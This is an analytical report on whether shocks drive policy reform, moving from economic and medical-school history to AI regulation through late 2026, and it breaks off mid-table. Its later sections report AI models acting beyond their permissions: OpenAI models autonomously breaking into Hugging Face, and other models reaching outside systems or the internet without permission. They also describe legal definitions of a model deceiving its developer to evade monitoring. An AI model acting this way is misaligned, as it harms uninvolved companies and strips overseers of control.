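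Crises seem to affect changes to an economy's basic rules differently from deficit cuts. *Crises, What Crises?* (Campos, Hsiao and Nugent, 2010) examines trade and labour-market liberalisation in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000, and finds that political crises mattered more than economic ones. *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* (Campos and Nugent, 2011), a column about the research, reports that economic crises had weak effects or, more often, made reform less likely. Political crises often brought freer trade but frequently set back labour-market reform.

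*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) is probably the most careful of these studies. It covers banking, inflation and debt crises in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. The researchers tracked seven indices of liberalisation, each scored from 0 to 1, in areas such as trade, banking and electricity. They compared the change in a country after a crisis with the change over the same years in countries that had not recently had one, which removes trends common to all the countries.

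In the five years after a crisis began, three of the seven indices fell by 6% to 9% of their average level, and none rose significantly. Autocracies accounted for most of the decline. In democracies no index changed significantly, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than about 0.04. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that autocrats protect powerful business interests after a crisis because they fear losing office, while elected governments get stuck between opposing camps.

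Their data also illustrate the selection problem. About 56% of the observations fall within five years of the start of a crisis, so more than half of the reforms would have followed a crisis even if they had happened at random dates.

"Reform" in these studies means freer markets, so a government that takes over failing banks or restricts the movement of money abroad scores lower on the index, although many voters would call that reform. Gokmen and colleagues found that large moves away from free markets became more likely after crises. So crises did sometimes bring major change, but in the opposite direction to what economists like Friedman hoped for.

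These results fit together reasonably well if a crisis mainly makes governments deal with whatever is in crisis. Nobody can ignore inflation of 1,000%, and lenders eventually stop financing a deficit. But loosening hiring rules is at most one possible response to a recession, and many people will argue for tightening them. Even so, Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, surveyed the evidence and concluded that economists did not yet fully understand how crises lead to reform, although the idea that they do is among the most widely accepted in the field.

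### What seems to raise the rate

The condition for reform with the strongest evidence is a government that is able to act. Besides the results on presidents and unified governments, Alesina and colleagues found that governments were more likely to fix deficits and inflation just after an election, when they had a fresh mandate and years before the next vote. But a government that is able to act may use its power to undo reforms. The autocracies that rolled back reforms after financial crises presumably faced fewer obstacles than the democracies that left policy unchanged.

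Reform also seems more likely when an organised group wants a particular change, and Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes is the best evidence for this. Most people who live through a flood lose interest in the issue once their house is repaired, while seismologists and structural engineers are still working on earthquakes five years later, when the building code comes up for revision. However, the comparison covers only two kinds of disaster in one country, and earthquakes differ from hurricanes in other ways.

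Reform is plausibly more likely when the harm is concentrated and people can attribute it to somebody. The Exxon Valdez spill involved one ship, one company and one stretch of coast. A heatwave may kill far more people, but they die in separate homes and nobody in particular is responsible. The support for this comes mostly from individual cases, which the selection problem makes unreliable. Natural disasters usually have no obvious culprit, so the weak results of Nohrstedt and colleagues may understate how often reform follows an industrial accident. But a company that gets the blame also has a reason to use its lawyers and lobbyists against reform.

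None of the cross-country studies measured whether a remedy was ready before the crisis. The evidence that a ready remedy helps comes from successful reforms whose proposals predated the crisis. A proper test would also count the proposals that were ready when a shock came but were not adopted. There are probably many of these, because advocates write proposals all the time. A ready remedy seems to make fast reform possible, but how much it raises the odds is unknown.

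### The Flexner report and the closing of medical schools

American medical education changed radically in the early twentieth century without a disaster to prompt it. In 1900 many medical schools were small businesses funded by students' fees. Some admitted people who had not finished high school and taught them with little laboratory work or contact with patients. In 1910 the Carnegie Foundation published a report by Abraham Flexner, an educator who had inspected medical schools across the United States and Canada. In it he described the bad ones by name. In the popular account, the report shocked the public and the bad schools closed.

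The closures had begun several years earlier. National History Day's *Public Reaction* quotes the historian E. Richard Brown's counts of American medical schools:

| Year | Medical schools | Average net loss per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 166 | – |
| 1910 | 133 | 5.5 |
| 1915 | 104 | 5.8 |
| 1929 | 76 | 2.0 |

The number of medical schools fell at almost the same speed before and after the 1910 Flexner report. Because fewer schools were left by 1910, the yearly percentage decline rose from about 3.6% to 4.8%. That increase could be due to the report or to pressure that was already building.

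The pressure came from advances in medical science and from the profession itself. Bacteriology and laboratory methods had made a good medical education much more expensive, and schools that depended on fees could not easily pay for it. The American Medical Association set up a council on medical education in 1904 and began inspecting and grading schools. State licensing boards raised their requirements, which made a degree from a poor school worth less. Flexner inspected schools with the association's help, and his report gave its campaign publicity and an author from outside the profession. This helped because doctors who wanted fewer medical schools also stood to gain from having fewer competitors.

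Flexner may have had more influence on the schools that survived. He later worked for the Rockefeller-funded General Education Board, which gave large sums to medical schools that followed the model he admired, with full-time professors, laboratories and a teaching hospital.

Some evidence suggests that the reform improved health. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (2025) compares American counties between 1900 and 1930 by how near they were to medical schools that closed, how many graduates those schools had produced, and when they closed. It found that closures reduced the number of physicians per person by 4% and that infant mortality fell. If that is right, the doctors those schools would have trained might have done more harm than good, at least to infants.

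The reform also did lasting damage, which shows that a profession reforming itself slowly can be as careless of the people it excludes as a legislature passing a law in a panic. Flexner recommended keeping only two of the seven medical schools for Black students, Howard and Meharry, and the other five had closed by the early 1920s. Enrolment records suggest that the medical association, the licensing boards and the lack of pre-medical education open to Black students did more than the report to close them.

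The Flexner report is better described as a well-timed push to a reform already in progress, because the number of schools had begun to fall six years before it came out. Someone who thinks that reform needs a crisis could call the report itself the shock, much as Germany's test results were in 2001, but that would not explain the earlier decline.

### Rules for genetic engineering before an accident

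Medical schools changed after decades of visible failure, but biologists made rules for genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone, as far as is known. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out precautions.

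In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on that work. They banned some experiments and set containment requirements for others, with stricter requirements for those that were potentially more dangerous. Laboratories had to comply to receive NIH funding. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience grew and the feared harms did not appear.

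This was easier than most regulation. The few people who understood the danger were the ones doing the experiments, and one funder had power over most of the American work. Almost no industry existed yet to object. Bills in Congress that would also have covered private companies failed. If the scientists' worry counts as one of Friedman's "perceived" crises, almost any precaution will confirm his theory.

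### Slow change and sudden events

In the cross-country samples, gradual change probably explains more than sudden events do. Most countries reported better disaster policy whether or not they had unusual disasters. Over three decades, the seven liberalisation indices rose before crises and, after an interruption, continued to rise. Medical schools closed steadily. In all of these cases, a researcher could have predicted the later situation fairly well from the trend alone.

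But comparisons between countries can miss shocks that affect all of them. The liberalisation trend became steeper in the early 1990s, just after communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe. Comparing countries within the same year removes worldwide influences, so an event that changed policy everywhere would look like part of the background trend. Similarly, governments adopted the Hyogo Framework in January 2005, less than four weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami. They had planned the conference before the tsunami, but the disaster surely focused their attention. The tsunami may therefore partly explain some of the improvement that countries later reported, regardless of their own disasters.

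Averages can also hide the changes that matter most. Creating a regulator or passing a first law is different from moving from 3.2 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Steady pressure seems to better explain how far a whole field moves over twenty years, but a shock may still determine the year a blocked bill passes, and sometimes what it contains, as Sputnik did for the education act of 1958.

### Applying this to a new technology

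These studies do not provide a rate that anyone could apply to AI. The 10% in the opening example is invented, and a real figure would depend heavily on how bad an event must be to count as a shock and how large a change must be to count as reform. The studies also measured things quite different from safety rules, such as deficits, tariffs and governments' opinions of their own disaster planning.

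Most governments already have agencies and laws for floods and banking crises, so a reform after another such event has to improve on what exists. With a new technology, there may be no law yet. This could make a first reform easier, because people have fewer established rules to defend and governments have not yet adopted basic measures. It could also make a first reform harder, because no agency has the staff or legal power to respond. Genetic engineering in 1975 is closer to AI in this respect, but it is a single case that involved a small research community and little money.

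A serious AI incident would be news everywhere on the same day. If a dozen countries then passed laws, that would be closer to one observation than to twelve. No country would be unaffected, so a study could not properly measure the shock's effect by comparing countries with and without it.

The amount of harm a crisis causes is a poor guide to the size of the response, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Birkland found it in American disasters, and Nohrstedt and colleagues found it across 85 countries using a different method. To predict whether an AI incident will lead to reform, it is probably more useful to ask who wants a specific change and whether the government in power can pass it than to ask how bad the incident was.

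## Did AI policy change mainly after shocks before July 2026?

Three events between 2021 and June 2026 were surprising enough to count as AI shocks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and powerful model in January 2025, and Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Each changed people's beliefs about what AI could do or who could build it, and none was an accident.

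Smaller scandals had already influenced AI rules. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) gives several examples, including a British algorithm for sorting visa applications that critics called discriminatory. The resulting measures mostly covered one use of AI at a time, while the first broad law, the EU AI Act, began as an ordinary legislative proposal.

### The EU started before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the draft combined bans on some uses with checks adapted from product safety law. It put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Regulating by use fits badly with a model that people can use for almost anything.

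The EU had begun to deal with general-purpose models before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT deserves only part of the credit it often gets for this. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that this position already had a new section on general-purpose AI, which could not have been written in six days. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces the Council's definition to an amendment from France, which had chaired the Council in the first half of 2022.

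*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's rapid spread caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes. The AI Act deal of 9 December 2023 created separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. France, Germany and Italy had argued only weeks before the deal that companies should regulate themselves, but the rules are binding and began to apply in August 2025. Without ChatGPT, the EU would almost certainly still have passed an AI Act, but probably with weaker rules for general-purpose models.

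Italy acted much faster. In spring 2023 its data protection authority accused OpenAI of collecting users' data unlawfully, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) notes that OpenAI restored access in April after making changes. The EU's 2016 privacy regulation already gave the authority the power to act, so it did not need a new law.

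### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The "ChatGPT shock" was several months of alarming news. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and thousands of people signed open letters warning about AI risks. Politicians did not always lead the response. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in Swedish newspapers and found, in preliminary results, that academics led a debate increasingly concerned with risk, while politicians said relatively little.

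The British government was an exception. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The Option Space, a newsletter that applies Kingdon's framework to these events, says ChatGPT opened the policy window for the institutes, but notes that Bletchley produced no binding agreement. The institutes could not require companies to hand over their models.

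This is the clearest case of a shock producing something new in AI policy. Researchers had suggested that governments should monitor AI systems themselves, but no government had a comparable body before 2023. A prime minister probably would not have invited world leaders to discuss frontier AI in a year when few voters had used a chatbot.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than the institutes by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The American institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a budget of about $15 million a year.

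### California tried twice

California passed its frontier AI law without a comparable shock. In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused serious harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the size of models instead of how people used them. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

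A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. No AI disaster had changed the governor's mind, but the new bill was much milder, dropping the audits and the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Their other main duties include reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law is binding, but Bullock (2026) complains in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied with a bare-bones document. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

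The path from SB 1047 to SB 53 looks like ordinary legislation. Legislators negotiated, experts reported, and companies objected less to SB 53's weaker rules. It is quite possible that nobody would have introduced either bill without the shock of ChatGPT, but Newsom signed SB 53 nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, which is a long time for a policy window to stay open.

### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

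DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched a leading OpenAI model on hard problems, even though the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China and DeepSeek had apparently spent much less on training. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

The timing mostly doesn't support the comparison with Sputnik, which suggests that DeepSeek pushed the American government into a race. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, but Republicans had promised to do so in their 2024 platform. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 23 January he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, four days before Nvidia's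 shares crashed.

Some restrictions did follow. Several American states and foreign governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, mainly because they feared for their data. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, but reversed course in July. DeepSeek itself avoided the strongest measure, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a committee of officials had approved adding the company, but that the department had published no additions since October, reportedly to avoid escalating tensions with China.

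DeepSeek therefore changed policy less than Sputnik did, and Congress passed nothing like the education act of 1958. But DeepSeek did strengthen the case for speed over safety. If a rival is catching up, testing models for months before release looks like part of the problem. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the government called its July action plan *Winning the Race*. Vance would probably have said much the same without DeepSeek, but the argument for speed lasted and weakened the White House's response to Mythos.

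### Mythos and the White House

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it publicly. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to large technology and security companies, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes these abilities to a general improvement in coding, which suggests that competitors would soon have them too.

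Until then, the Trump administration had mostly responded to AI safety laws by trying to stop states from passing them. After Mythos, officials considered requiring companies to submit their models for review before release, and even creating a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying parts of it might get in the way of America's lead over China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the review period shrank from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the final version.

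Trump signed the weaker order on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The section containing this invitation states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The order did bind federal agencies. Later in June, the government's cybersecurity agency told civilian departments to fix the most dangerous flaws within 72 hours, because AI tools were shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

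This response fits the event unusually well. Mythos could find software flaws, and the government responded by speeding up repairs and testing models' hacking abilities. After Sputnik, by contrast, Congress paid for school laboratories. The White House had resisted oversight, and its change of position is also the best example in this period of such a shift soon after a shock, though it went only as far as a voluntary scheme.

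The White House abandoned the voluntary approach within two weeks. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut off public access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic blocked the workaround. The controls were binding, but officials had improvised them from a law written for other purposes.

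### A bill looking for a Democrat

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote in CommonWealth Beacon's *Congress must act now on AI* that after Mythos she "went to work trying to change" the lack of federal AI rules. On 4 June she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo an audit every six months. In exchange, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

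Most of the draft's main ideas predated Mythos. Bullock notes that some of the transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53. The auditors would be government-licensed private organisations, much like the licensed private regulators that the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) still argued for the idea, and Hadfield publicly supported the draft.

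Obernolte had also spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws. If Trahan's account is right, Mythos is the reason he found one. That account calls for some caution, because many Democrats disliked the concession on state laws, and an emergency makes such a compromise easier to defend. The two sponsors' joint article, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions the White House order and the state laws but not Mythos. Still, Trahan gave the same explanation before and after the draft came out, and the timing fits. Mythos probably brought the draft forward, but the draft did not become law. The sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

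Illinois went further than the White House, with less controversy. Its legislature passed SB 315 in the weeks around the White House order, with no votes against it in the House and five in the Senate, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as based on the California and New York laws, with the important addition of a yearly independent audit. One sponsor alluded to Mythos at the signing, but Illinois might well have passed the bill anyway, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it and two large states had already tested the approach.

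### Weaker rules without a shock

AI policy also moved toward looser regulation, mostly for ordinary political reasons. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop the proposal. Trump demanded a single national standard that November, and a month later ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the White House asked Congress for a national standard again in March 2026. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado replaced the law with a milder one.

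The EU also retreated. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the technical standards that companies needed were late and European businesses complained about the burden. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the delay took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties planned for August 2026 and August 2027 moved to December 2027 and August 2028. Mythos arrived during this process but did not stop it, perhaps because the high-risk duties mostly concern matters such as hiring and credit. The rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers had strengthened partly because of ChatGPT, stayed in force.

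### Which changes needed a shock?

| Change | What existed before | Binding? | Part played by a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main rules | Commission proposal of 2021 | Yes, partly delayed | Little |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Council text of 2022 | Yes | ChatGPT strengthened them |
| Bletchley and the safety institutes | Research proposals | No | ChatGPT drove them |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 1047 | Yes | Little after ChatGPT |
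| American shift towards racing, 2025 | Campaign promises | Partly | DeepSeek reinforced it |
| White House order, June 2026 | A small testing institute | On agencies only | Mythos drove it |
| Export controls on Anthropic | General export law | Yes, for 18 days | The Fable workaround, after Mythos |
| Draft Great American AI Act | State laws and the 2019 audit idea | No | Mythos probably accelerated it |
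| Illinois law | Laws in two other states | Yes | Perhaps a little help from Mythos |
| Delays in the EU, pressure on state laws | Business complaints, late standards | Mostly | Little |

The claim that AI policy changes mainly through shocks fits the executive branch fairly well but fits legislatures badly. Presidents and ministers created institutes, called summits and reversed their positions within months. The lasting duties on companies came from the EU and a few American states, where legislators had usually started work before the shocks or borrowed text from elsewhere.

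This count depends on treating each law as a separate case. If legislators came to care about frontier AI only because of ChatGPT, then one shock led to most of the laws in the table. But AI was spreading steadily anyway, so legislators would probably have noticed it before long, and ChatGPT may have made them notice only a year or two earlier.

The fast binding measures also relied on existing legal powers that roughly fitted the problem, which let Italy's privacy authority and the US Commerce Department act within weeks. American officials had no power to make a company test its model or fix a particular weakness, so in June 2026 they used export controls to stop foreigners from using the model.

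## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 change?

On 11 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems entirely by themselves. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing for certain whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that they were its own.

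The incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Mythos did, because it was an accident with a victim, and officials and the public learned of it at about the same time. The direct harm was small. According to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the models reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials.

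Many people in AI safety had been expecting an incident like this. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would put enough public pressure on policymakers. By early December the incident had contributed to many bills, a pause in OpenAI's training and probably a voluntary accord with the White House, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

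### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

At first neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face asked for new rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead told Kahn and Forlini that defenders needed open models they could use without asking permission. The company had defended itself with a Chinese model because the safeguards on American models kept blocking legitimate security work.

OpenAI changed its own practices within weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training after the incident, the first time it had paused any development over safety. Its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the changes to both the attack and OpenAI's finding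 that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI would probably have tightened its rules somewhat for Astra even without the July incident.

Anthropic said in mid-August that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

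In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resignation went viral, and that the next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of one of its models reaching real outside systems during a test. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. He also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but did not announce similar commitments.

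Almost immediately after the pledges, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that competitors who agree to slow down together are breaking antitrust law. In July, CNAS had anticipated a similar problem and suggested that the government issue guidance saying that good-faith cooperation on controlling AI would not raise antitrust concerns.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after one of its research models gained limited internet access without permission. Lau and colleagues date this pause to 25 September. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

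Training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days, which would put its start around 20 September. It was shorter than the August pause. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to tighten security, bar internet access and have teams of AI agents test its defences. Outside evaluators had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. By mid-November a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public.

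The pauses were real but short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end each one. The new security measures will probably matter more than the lost weeks of training.

### OpenAI asks for binding rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), whose title borrows Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wanted Congress, before it adjourned, to require testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. The rules would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models.

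OpenAI's position on AI legislation changed less than it appears. OpenAI had already supported the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it now endorsed some California bills that it had previously declined to endorse, citing "the recent jump in capabilities." Lehane pointed to Astra, early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, but did not mention Hugging Face by name.

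One proposal, however, clearly came out of the July incident. OpenAI wanted companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security controls and protected systems were breached by their models during development or testing. This closely describes what had happened to Hugging Face.

### The White House and other executives

The incident alone did not change the White House's position much. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that officials briefed Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, who was monitoring the situation. In mid-September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

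Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its official name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

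The White House had been considering self-regulation before it knew about OpenAI's part in the attack. In mid-July it was reviewing a proposal for an industry standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, and Hassabis had published a similar idea. The accord's main remedy had therefore already been proposed, and the alarm of the summer and autumn gave the president and the companies a reason to sign an agreement.

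The accord had no deadlines at first. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first ones on 3 December. The companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. It might face embarrassment, which pushed some nuclear utilities to act after Three Mile Island, but those utilities also knew that a regulator could shut down a plant.

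The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can legally compel companies to answer its questions. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry begun over the summer, and was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, among other things. Like Italy's privacy authority in 2023, the commission was using a power it already had. But a consumer protection agency can most easily ask whether a company misled its customers, which would not be Hugging Face's complaint.

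In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham said he worried that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a concern closer to Coxon's subject than to the Hugging Face incident. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a law. The compact was still a proposal in early December.

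### The states' reporting laws missed the incident

California, New York and Illinois already required frontier AI companies to report "critical safety incidents", and Illinois's governor had signed that state's law only five days before the attack. Yet OpenAI arguably had no duty to report what happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the definition, which is the same in all three laws. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires all of the following:

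- the model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside a test designed to provoke it;
- it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think that the July incident arguably meets the first two conditions and that the last is the hardest to meet. They also object that the definition requires a company to establish that catastrophic risk has increased before it sends the report that might help others judge that risk. Even a mandatory report would need little more than a date and a short summary. For details, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to publish.

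The two California laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, after the incident, deal with AI assessors and auditors rather than widening this definition, which would have been an obvious fix. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and rules for their independence. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. The laws should make audits more trustworthy, and Illinois will need good auditors for the yearly audits it now requires, but the laws do little about an incident that a company does not disclose.

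OpenAI endorsed the two bills on the day Newsom signed them, too late to affect the legislature's votes. The summer's news may have made the governor's decision easier, but California had been developing its own rules for two years and might well have passed these laws anyway.

In September, Florida took a more drastic approach and asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

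### Congress writes bills

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), the bill would cover companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. Covered companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Reuters adds that the Department of Homeland Security could step in when a model took a risky action that its developer had not intended. The sponsors had probably started writing the bill before OpenAI's announcement, because a congressional office would struggle to draft it overnight.

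Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte were already working on the FRONTIER Act before the incident. They developed it from the Commerce Department parts of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. In *What They're Saying*, Trahan says they spent seven weeks revising it in response to comments, which dates the work from early June to about 23 July. They narrowed the section that overrode state laws and strengthened the rules on audits and incident reports. The largest developers would answer to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. One supporter praised the bill as the opposite of a "panic bill". OpenAI's admission came at a lucky time for the sponsors, but too late to explain most of the text.

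Other proposals predated OpenAI's disclosure. On 25 June Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents. Senator Mark Warner had proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill for a testing programme at the Energy Department, and they pressed for a vote on it a year later.

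None of these bills got far before the midterm elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. In the Senate, the majority leader was working with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on a bill, but doubted it would make any progress. According to Roll Call, Republican senators did not discuss AI in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the alarm.

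Supporters then tried to fast-track two AI safety bills in the Senate, but Republicans blocked them. The usual fast-track procedure requires every senator's consent, so the block does not show how an ordinary vote would have gone. Party leaders gave no sign that they would schedule one.

By early December members had three more ambitious proposals to choose from, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

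| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
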